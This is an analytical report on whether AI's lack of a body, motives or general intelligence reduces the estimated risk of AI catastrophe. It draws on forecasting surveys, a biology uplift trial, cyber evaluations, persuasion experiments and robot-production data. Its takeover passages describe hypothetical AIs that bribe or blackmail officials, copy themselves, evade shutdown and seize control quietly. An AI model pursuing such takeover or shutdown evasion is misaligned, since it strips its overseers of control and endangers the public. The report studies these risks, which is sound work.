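Experts expect rapid AI progress to cause some harms that a death toll would not include. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The median expert also expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid, compared with $46 billion if it is slow. Neither outcome requires an AI with a body or its own aims, and neither is included in the catastrophe figures.

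### The scenario tree of 2023

Neither the tournament nor the panel's ninth wave divides the probability of a large catastrophe among causes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, divides the probability between catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI and all other AGI-related catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI makes more likely while people still control the AI.

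The estimate of total risk starts from forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public post predictions. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 46% chance that an AI failure would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened. Multiplying the two gives about 17%. Dividing that by 65%, the probability of AGI by 2070 taken from Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, gives a 26% risk in a world where AGI arrives by then.

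Next they supposed that an AGI catastrophe had happened and asked what kind of world it had happened in. They put four questions in order:

- Was competition between AI developers intense or mild?
- Did AI abilities take off fast or slowly?
- Did one AI system dominate, or several?
- Did the AI have the goals that people intended?

Four questions with two answers each give sixteen branches. The writers gave each answer a probability that depended on the earlier answers. For example, they gave intense competition 60%, a fast take-off given intense competition 50%, a single dominant system given both 60%, and misaligned goals given all three 70%. Multiplying these gives about 13%, their estimate of the share of AGI catastrophes on that branch.

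They then estimated what share of each branch's catastrophes would involve losing control of an AGI. The estimates ranged from 1%, for a world with mild competition, slow progress and one well-aligned system, to 70%. Weighting the branches by their probabilities gave 35% for loss of control and 65% for everything else.

The last step was to estimate how often humanity would never recover. The writers assumed that people who still control an AI, even a misaligned one, would probably have some means of limiting the damage. They therefore judged loss-of-control catastrophes much harder to recover from:

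| Given AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Share with no recovery | about 63% | about 35% | 45% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |

Loss of control accounts for about a third of the catastrophes and 49% of the existential risk (5.7 of 11.7 percentage points). That 49% is well above the share of about a third for the two scenarios in which AIs take control in the 2020 survey. Both figures include control lost by any means, so the part that depends on robots must be smaller.

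The writers calculated the 49% from single numbers instead of ranges, and they acknowledge that using ranges might overturn their conclusion. They assumed that loss of control causes 35% of the catastrophes, but nobody has measured this, so an error of 10 or 15 points would be small. If the recovery rates stay the same, loss of control's share of the existential risk drops to 37% if it causes 25% of the catastrophes and rises to 64% if it causes 50%.

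The writers set the branch probabilities by hand, without data, and their reasons often amount to finding an outcome "somewhat likely". They checked that the order of the four questions made no real difference, which is useful but can't correct the probabilities. The most influential number may be the 70% ceiling on the share of catastrophes attributed to loss of control. Even in a world of fierce competition, sudden progress and several misaligned AGIs, the writers attribute at least 30% of catastrophes to something else. Someone who thinks such a world would almost certainly end in a takeover would raise the ceiling, and the final share would rise with it.

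The 17% starting total is also uncertain. Hadshar lists a different Metaculus figure, 3.99%, for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Using it would cut the existential risk from 11.7% to just under 3%, but the near-even split would stay the same because the total multiplies both halves equally. Cotra's model also gave a chance of AGI by 2070 above 65%, and using a higher chance would lower the 26%.

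A more serious problem is that the Metaculus question doesn't match the way the writers used it. The question about AI failures was part of a series that treated nuclear war and biological disasters as separate causes, so many users presumably counted an AI-assisted pandemic as a biological disaster. If so, the 46% already excludes much of what the writers put under "everything else", and loss of control should account for more than 35% of it.

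The death threshold also makes loss of control look rarer and more violent than it might be. The definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia, but the starting total includes only events that kill at least a tenth of the population. That excludes cases where an AI takes control quietly through money, blackmail and loyal officials, which are the takeovers that need the fewest robots.

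### Do sceptics already count the lack of a body?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk work together to find out what would change their minds, a method called adversarial collaboration. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. After eight weeks of reading, calls and written debate, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants.

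The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years. The project, like the scenario tree, therefore excludes any takeover that would leave the economy running and most people alive.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. So the objection that AI needs a body to become intelligent can't explain their low risk estimates.

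In their written comments, forecasters repeatedly doubted AI's ability to act in the physical world. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that some sceptics cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than the movement and handling that come naturally to a small child. These sceptics expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its cognition, and thought it would need those skills to gain power over resources. A sceptic with the alias Ash, who mentioned knowing how hard machines are to keep running, doubted most extinction scenarios "w/o crazy advancement in robotics". A concerned participant with the alias Quentin replied that AI could work through people, with bribery or blackmail if necessary, or act entirely through computer systems. Quentin added that a government might misuse an AI and then lose control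 of it.

The organisers also tested this disagreement by asking forecasters for the chance of an existential catastrophe if each of various events happened by 2030. From the answers, they calculated the chance if the event did not happen. One event was an AI assembling a complicated scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, as a test of general robotic skill. The table shows the median answers for this and three other events.

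| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-controlled robot builds the model car | 0.20% / 0.12% | 25% / 20% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 1.00% / 0.10% | 20% / 21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Top superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% |

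The sceptics' estimate rises tenfold if AI manipulates an election or learns to evade shutdown, but less than doubles if it learns to use robotic hands. The organisers also measured how much the answer to each question would be expected to change someone's forecast, and the robot question scored zero for the median sceptic. The sceptics' estimates therefore seem to be low mostly because they doubt that AI would seek power and could escape control. They called theoretical arguments for such behaviour unconvincing and wanted to see actual examples.

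This evidence is limited because participants spent about ten minutes on each of these questions, except the one about evading shutdown, which got an hour. Building a model car is also much simpler than running a mine or a chip factory. The sceptic with the alias Flint, for example, listed the need for "major physical penetration in our lives" among the sceptics' best arguments, gave the model-car test a 75% chance of success, and put the risk at 1.1% whether or not the test succeeded. Someone can consistently believe that a takeover requires machines everywhere and that one dexterous robot doesn't make it more likely.

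The concerned participants said that AI doesn't need robots, but robots mattered more to them than to the sceptics. All of them would become more worried if the robot passed the test, and their median estimate would be 25% instead of 20%. That five-point gap doesn't measure how much of their estimated risk depends on robots, because most participants treated each event as evidence about the state of the world. They would also take a skilful robot in 2030 as a sign that AI in general had advanced quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the test result would, on average, remove just under 3% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, with success and failure weighted by their probability.

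The sceptics' physical doubts show more clearly in their answers to a different question. Asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic answered 1%, about eight times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant answered 32%, only about one and a half times their figure. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations for the sceptics' gap, including the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the chance that society would respond successfully. The first is a doubt that AI could physically reach everyone, and it would lower the sceptics' estimate of extinction far more than their estimate of mass death.

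#### Who or what would cause extinction

The participants also divided the chance of extinction by 2100 among causes, which none of the other forecasters had done:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People cause it by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Deliberate action by AI accounts for about three-quarters of the concerned group's estimated extinction risk and about a third of the sceptics'. Misuse accounts for 3% of the concerned group's and half of the sceptics'. These shares use totals made by adding up medians, which is a crude method, but the pattern is too strong to be explained by the method alone. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 600 for the chance that AI will set out to exterminate people, and by a factor of about 17 for the chance that people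 will use AI to do it.

The embodiment objection applies to deliberate action by AI, which accounts for much more of the concerned group's estimate than of the sceptics'. It could remove a good deal of the risk for someone who starts at 20%, but a sceptic who accepted it in full would keep most of an already tiny estimate. Each group had only eleven members, and the organisers chose them for their disagreement, so other people may divide their estimates quite differently. Both groups' figures also cover only extinction, and the split might be different for all AI catastrophes.

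#### Delay and reduction

The sceptics' doubts about physical takeover seem to postpone the risk more than they remove it. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group estimated a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics estimated 30%. But the concerned group put 35 percentage points of its estimate before 2100 and 1 point after 2200, while the sceptics put 7.6 points before 2100 and 20 after 2200. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

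The sceptics expect very intelligent AI this century, so they need other reasons for the centuries of delay they predict. They mentioned slow progress in physical skills, a "long tail" of important tasks that still need people, high costs, and deliberate decisions not to use the technology. Some of these restate the physical-reach objection as claims about timing. A forecast that stops at 2100 treats a catastrophe delayed by a hundred years the same as one that never happens. We can't work out from the sceptics' answers how much this lowered their 0.12% estimate, but it clearly had some effect, so anyone who discounts that number because of the objection will be partly counting the same reason twice.

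## Would the objection also reduce the risk from misuse, cyberattack, persuasion and structural failure?

The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project attributed about half of their small extinction risk to people misusing AI. Someone who misuses AI already has a body and motives, so the embodiment objection has little force for several pathways other than takeover. It still has some force outside takeover, because growing a virus takes practised hands and an economy that could do without workers would need machines for the manual jobs.

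### When people supply the goals

According to the motivation version of the objection, an AI cannot want anything because nothing is at stake for it. Even if this is true, the capability, planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith assumes in a single machine could be divided between a person and a machine. The person could do the planning and understand the value of power, while the machine supplied the capability.

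In a variant of Bostrom's paperclip story, the system is superb at engineering, hacking and writing persuasive messages but never makes a plan of its own. Its owner, who wants power, decides when to act and when to stay hidden, breaks his scheme into tasks the system can do, and protects the system from anyone who might find it. If he succeeds, everyone else loses control of the future, as they would have to Bostrom's machine.

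An intelligence agency could attempt something similar by directing an AI to enter foreign government networks and make other institutions dependent on services that only the agency can provide. People spent years planning the Stuxnet attack and gathering the intelligence for it, and the worm itself had no aims.

Misuse can cause a catastrophe even if the AI has no motives, because a person can supply them. A defender of the motivation version could correctly reply that this only moves the agent from the machine to the person, since the owner and the system together have goals and plans. The motivation version does rule out a machine that needs no supervisor. One person can direct only so many systems. A group has to talk, spend money and recruit, which gives the police something to find, and its members can quarrel or lose their nerve. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies, working for themselves,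 would avoid most of those limits. But a scenario like his counts as misaligned takeover, so ruling it out barely reduces the risk from misuse.

### What experts expect from AI and biology

Biological weapons are the kind of misuse that worries forecasters most when they think about mass death, and they are also where hands matter. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how the chance would change if AI had certain abilities. The forecasters' answers were similar to the experts', whose medians were:

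| Supposition | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts stood by their answers, their estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%. If that annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the baseline, though the experts gave figures for only one year. These numbers cannot replace the catastrophe estimates from the tournaments, because an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 8,000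 times as deadly as the smallest one the question covered.

The influenza question is the closest these forecasts come to asking about manual skill. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI got half of all non-experts through the laboratory work, and at 1.5% if AI reached a certain score on a question-and-answer test. If a lack of laboratory skill were the main protection, the first estimate should have been much higher than the second. The gap is too small to mean much, and some experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI would also help skilled people. Still, they don't seem to have thought of laboratory skill as the barrier that kept the risk low.

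The safeguards row covers measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving forbidden help, and a legal requirement for companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards remove most of the added risk, and neither depends on whether AI has a body.

### Whether AI can teach laboratory skills

Biologists call know-how that is hard to write down *tacit knowledge*. Some of it is manual skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them, which a language model has never practiced. The physical-reach version of the objection can therefore take a new form, that an AI adviser can't train someone in these skills because it has no hands.

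Before 2025, researchers had tested this in laboratories only with ten people or fewer, or over short periods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, without being taught the techniques, on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that laboratories use as a research tool. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and gave the other half only the internet.

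Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. About 69% of them kept a culture of human cells alive through three rounds of growth, against 55% of the others, and they did so roughly six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

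One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that most of the experts and superforecasters who had predicted the outcome were surprised that AI had not enabled novices to complete the bench work, and that several people lowered their risk estimates, but only somewhat. These revisions are the closest available evidence to a direct measurement of the dependence fraction for biological misuse.

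A lack of manual skill may not have been the reason for the failures, however. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a practised eye, but novices did far better at it than expected, even without AI. The people with AI had most trouble choosing which pieces of DNA to join together, a task that began with a problem on a screen and on which the models often gave wrong answers. On the other hand, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn techniques by watching them.

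Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the chat logs and laboratory notebooks to separate bad advice from bad technique. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right DNA. Only 12 of them (about 21%) finished the task, which makes the bench work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them right. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people who had requested any materials were using the wrong pieces, and four others had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose attempt could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

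The 41% may overstate how well the other participants would have done had they chosen correctly, since people who did so were perhaps also more careful at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the embodiment reading of the trial, because an AI can stop giving wrong advice without acquiring a body. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial with current models would probably find that they help more, though how much more is a guess until someone runs it.

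Even perfect advice would leave some of the barrier in place, and how much depends on how long the skills take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and spot common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience protects us less than people suppose.

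Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent engineered pandemics, and their claim about the simplest route rests on their own judgement. The trial run by the research group Active Site is some evidence against it, since eight weeks was too short for nearly all participants. But the skills are common, with American universities awarding about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and the argument that people lack hands-on skill does not apply to a trained biologist.

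Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't cover trained biologists or teams. It also leaves out some physical obstacles a real attacker would face, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. METR's author thinks trials with expert teams are possible but substantially harder to run.

The physical-reach version of the objection therefore removes some of the risk from novices and very little of the risk from experts. The share of the total risk it removes depends on who the likely attackers are, and should shrink as models give better advice. The intelligence version also removes part of the risk. AI already has the knowledge to help with known methods, whether or not that counts as intelligence, but a limit on machine intelligence might rule out weapons unlike any that people have designed.

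### Cyberattack and physical damage

Computer networks are the natural home of a bodiless system, so the objection should be weakest here. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the strongest recent result. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts and costs:

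| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An attack on a real company would be harder, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, given this result, the intelligence version of the objection would remove almost none of the risk from cyberattack. Breaking into networks doesn't seem to require whatever common sense a disembodied machine may lack. Software follows consistent rules and gives immediate feedback, and Ma and Narayanan expect an agent to learn without a body under those conditions.

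The motivation version removes little of the risk either, because attackers bring their own aims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Attacks that an AI began for its own purposes would fall under misaligned takeover.

The physical-reach version of the objection is worth examining for cyberattacks, because a cyberattack has to stop or damage something physical, such as a power grid or a water plant, to kill people. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the most relevant test. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview defeated Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had managed it. Industrial control systems are the computers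 that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers, so an AI that controls one can move heavy equipment without having any of its own.

Software can act on the physical world wherever people have connected machines to networks, and human attackers were using it this way before modern AI. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges by changing their speed. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely.

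The Ukrainian attack also shows how manual repair limits the damage. Power returned within hours because workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and a hacker with no body can't stop them. To kill a tenth of humanity, an attack would have to cut off power, water and food across many countries and keep them off despite repairs, and no recorded cyberattack has come close to that. An attack that cost more than $100 billion, the threshold in Saeri and colleagues' survey, is much easier to imagine, since businesses lose money from the first hour.

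Repair crews limit the damage from a cyberattack whether or not the objection is sound, and a forecaster who considers cyberattacks has presumably already accounted for the crews. The physical-reach version of the objection therefore doesn't remove a large share of cyber risk. Accepting it would change the estimate only for someone who had imagined an AI using robots to fight off the engineers.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Its head, Richard Horne, warned company directors that they might one day have to explain empty shelves and dark buildings. When he spoke in early November, experts were seeing many more software flaws but no matching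 rise in their exploitation. The NCSC expected defenders to keep an advantage because they own their systems and can change them.

Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed it partly to cheap, capable models that anyone can download. The attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. This is good evidence that AI makes ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent, but poor evidence about mass death, which would require a different kind of attack, not just more attacks.

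### From changed opinions to catastrophe

Persuasion is the obvious way for an AI that can't act physically to get people to act for it. The best experiments have measured changes in political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The conversations moved people towards the model's position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale on average, and by about 16 points in the most persuasive setup. When the researchers surveyed some participants again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

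Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, and packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, which goes against the usual fears about manipulation. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

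These are large effects for political persuasion, but several steps separate them from a catastrophe. The participants had agreed to a conversation as part of a study, whereas most voters would end it immediately. If a campaign got a fifth of the American electorate to talk to its chatbot, and all of them moved by 3.9 points, average opinion would shift by less than one point. That could still decide a close election, but the other side can build a chatbot too, and the result would be a catastrophe only if the winner then abolished elections or started a war.

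Takeover stories usually rely on a different kind of persuasion, in which an AI convinces a few well-placed people to do something they know is serious, such as handing over access to a weapons system. Neither experiment tested this, so they don't show how often an AI could recruit an accomplice. They do show that AI can change minds cheaply and at scale, but getting an official to like a tax proposal a little more is very different from getting them to commit treason. Fraudsters and spies also rely more on money, fear and false identities than on arguments.

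The physical-reach version of the objection removes almost none of the risk from persuasion, because the people who are persuaded can act physically themselves. The motivation version also removes little when a party or a government chooses the message. It matters more to the 2023 sceptics' answer about elections. Their risk estimate rose tenfold if an AI swayed a vote *on its own initiative*, and they seem to have been reacting to the initiative at least as much as to the persuasion. An AI that acts on its own initiative belongs with misaligned takeover.

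The intelligence version of the objection has a better claim to reduce the risk from persuasion. Someone who agrees with Mitchell about common sense and the body might doubt that a machine will ever understand people well enough to manipulate whole societies. The measured effects of AI persuasion are too moderate to refute this, but they show that AI can be more persuasive than an advertisement without having a body. The objection could therefore remove only the extreme cases, but the reduction in risk might not be small, because those cases are the most likely to lead to catastrophe.

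### Losing control without a takeover

Structural failure has no attacker, so critics cannot object that the attacker lacks the physical means or motive. Some people who reject the takeover scenario accept a version of this one. *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, a 2023 Scientific American essay by a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston's ethics centre, dismisses the paperclip scenario as science fiction, partly because AI lacked independent access to enough critical infrastructure to do that kind of damage. Yet the essay predicts that people will lose the ability to make judgements, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, as they hand more of them to algorithms. It suggests that humanity would survive this in a diminished form.

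In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that starts in a similar way and ends much worse. Their premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on songs, beliefs and news. Voting and law also keep institutions responsive, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these formal controls work partly because institutions need people.

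AI then becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people, one role at a time:

- In the *economy*, companies replace workers to keep up with their rivals. Wages make up less of total income, so what ordinary people want to buy has less influence on what companies produce.
- In the *state*, tax revenue comes increasingly from AI companies and less from employees. Automated administration and security need fewer officials, police and soldiers who might refuse an order. Governments that live off oil already show how a state behaves when it doesn't need its citizens' work.
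- In *culture*, AI systems write more of what people read and watch, and become their companions. Ideas can then spread because they suit the machines and companies that distribute them, whether or not they are good for people.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Rich companies that need few workers can lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has reason to agree. AI-made media may persuade the public that nothing is wrong. A company that insists on keeping people in charge loses customers, and a country that does so falls behind its rivals. Eventually, people might keep their votes and legal rights but be unable to change anything important, and possibly unable to secure what they need to live.

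*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a risk that doesn't require an AI to seize or want anything. Heylighen found it reassuring that developers and markets select AI systems for usefulness, but in this scenario that selection causes the problem. Markets reward systems that are useful to whoever is paying, and as people earn less, they account for less of the spending. The motivation version of the objection could be entirely correct without reducing this risk.

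The argument has weak points. People could own shares in the AI companies or tax them, and a voter with a good AI adviser might defend her interests better than voters do now. Kulveit and colleagues reply that whoever holds back loses out to competitors. That reply is strong between countries but weaker within one, where a government can impose the same rule on every company. Nobody has measured how much of a government's respect for its citizens comes from needing their labour rather than from law, habit and belief. If only a small part does, it would matter less if governments stopped needing that labour.

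#### Does the process need robots?

Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism depends on institutions no longer needing people, and today they need people for a great deal of physical work. Without capable robots, AI could replace accountants, programmers and journalists but not nurses, electricians or farm workers, who could still strike. The physical-reach version of the objection is therefore a reason to lower the estimated risk from this pathway, perhaps a stronger one than it is for any of the other three.

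Parts of the process need no robots, however. Culture works almost entirely through words, sounds and images. Much of government is office work, as are many of the jobs through which people influence institutions from the inside, such as those of officials, lawyers, managers and reporters. If AI filled those posts, manual workers would still have their jobs, but fewer people in authority would have any reason to listen to them.

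People can also be needed without having power. For most of recorded history, rulers depended on peasants, serfs and slaves for food, and gave them almost no say. Workers in industrial countries gained more influence when they could organise, in factories and cities where a strike hurt the owners quickly. An AI-run economy could need human labour and still make organising difficult, through surveillance or instructions so detailed that any worker could replace any other. Cotra's question about how much expertise an AI's workers would need matters here too, because workers who need less expertise are easier to replace if they protest.

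Robots make the most difference to physical force, because a ruler without them depends on soldiers and police to obey. This applies equally to a person who uses AI to seize power, the danger that the leaders surveyed in February 2026 most wanted more work on. If AI never got beyond software, that person would still need many human accomplices, and disempowerment would probably be slower and easier to reverse.

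The intelligence version would reduce risk more. Kulveit and colleagues' process requires AI that can compete with people in nearly every role, which is close to what critics in this tradition say a disembodied system can't do. If they were right, companies would keep hiring people for whatever the machines did badly, and being needed would still protect people. The erosion of judgement described in the *Scientific American* essay would continue, because it requires only that people be willing to let a mediocre algorithm decide. Countries would also still race to build narrow AI weapons. Most of the risk of permanent disempowerment would disappear, but only if the strong form of this version is true, and AI's progress at office work and mathematics has made that form hard to defend.

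### The dependence of each pathway

The table gives a rough dependence fraction for each pathway, assuming the version of the objection at the top of the column is true in its strong form. "Near none" means that almost all the pathway's risk would remain, "partial" that a noticeable share would go but most would stay, and "large" that most would go. These are judgements from the evidence above, since experts have not been surveyed on them. Cyberattack has its own row, so the misuse row covers mainly biological weapons. The table excludes anything an AI does for its own ends, which counts under misaligned takeover.

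| Pathway | Intelligence version | Motivation version | Physical-reach version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | **Partial.** AI already knows enough to help with known methods; new kinds of weapon might need more intelligence. | **Near none.** People supply the motive. | **Partial.** Novices still need bench skills that advice alone may not give them; trained biologists have them already. |
| Cyberattack | **Near none.** AI already breaks into well-protected test networks. | **Near none.** Attackers choose the targets. | **Near none.** Machines already connected to networks do the damage. |
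| Persuasion | **Partial.** Moderate effects need no body; manipulating a whole society might need a deeper understanding of people. | **Near none.** Campaigns and governments choose the message. | **Near none.** Words need no hands, and the people they persuade have their own. |
| Structural failure | **Large.** Institutions would still need people if AI could not replace them in most roles. | **Near none.** Competition drives the process, and no AI has to want anything. | **Partial.** Manual workers, soldiers and police would keep some leverage; office work, government and culture could still change hands. |

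## Would better robots undo the reduction?

Only the physical-reach version of the embodiment objection describes a limit that engineers are working to remove. AI systems lack good machines to direct today. If companies build and sell such machines by the million, an AI could one day direct them, and this limit would no longer protect people. The objection would then lower the estimated risk only for the years before that happened.

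The motivation and intelligence versions, if true, would not stop applying just because robots became common. On Heylighen's view, a million robots would have no more at stake than one chatbot. Bakshi's criticism of how current robots learn would apply however many of them people bought.

Some kinds of robot could still matter to both the intelligence and motivation versions. A machine that learned everything through its body, as a child does, might satisfy the condition in the intelligence version. On the softer enactivist accounts, a network of factories and robots that repaired and rebuilt itself would come closer to having its own goals than any machine does now. An AI would need the same kind of network to manage without human workers, so building one could end the physical-reach version and also weaken the motivation version.

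### Robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics.

Humanoid robots are far rarer. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly output has been doubling:

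| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

They don't trust the humanoid trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, not work.

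The stock of 5 million industrial robots is also a poor measure of what an AI could do with them. Most follow a fixed script, such as welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An AI that took over a welding robot's software could use it to weld car frames but not to mend a pump.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, looked for the best evidence on robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. Robots already deliver food in several cities and carry goods around warehouses. Handling objects is much harder for them:

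| Task | Best result by early 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and stowing warehouse goods | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed | Commercial use |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate over an hour, four times slower than a worker | Works in the laboratory |
| Putting a key in a lock and turning it | Five times slower than a person, on locks the robot had probably trained on | Limited, in the laboratory |
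| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Nobody had attempted the whole task | Limited, in the laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | One robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Early research |

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining. Slowness matters less, since a robot can work twenty hours a day. Building sites and homes can't be arranged around robots the way a warehouse can. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's latest AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks.

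Running a power station or chip factory without people would involve a lot of work like that in the bottom rows of the table, with unfamiliar faults and parts in awkward places. So the physical-reach version is correct about 2026 for the stage of a takeover that most needs machines.

The reduction is less secure when it comes to the use of force. Denain and Rivière report that after the war in Ukraine began, world production of small drones with a live video feed passed 2 million a year, starting from workshops with no proper factories. People fly most of those drones, but a drone needs far less skill to kill than a robot needs to repair a turbine. Robots could therefore become good enough to help an AI hold power well before they are good enough to replace its workers.

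### When robots might be good enough

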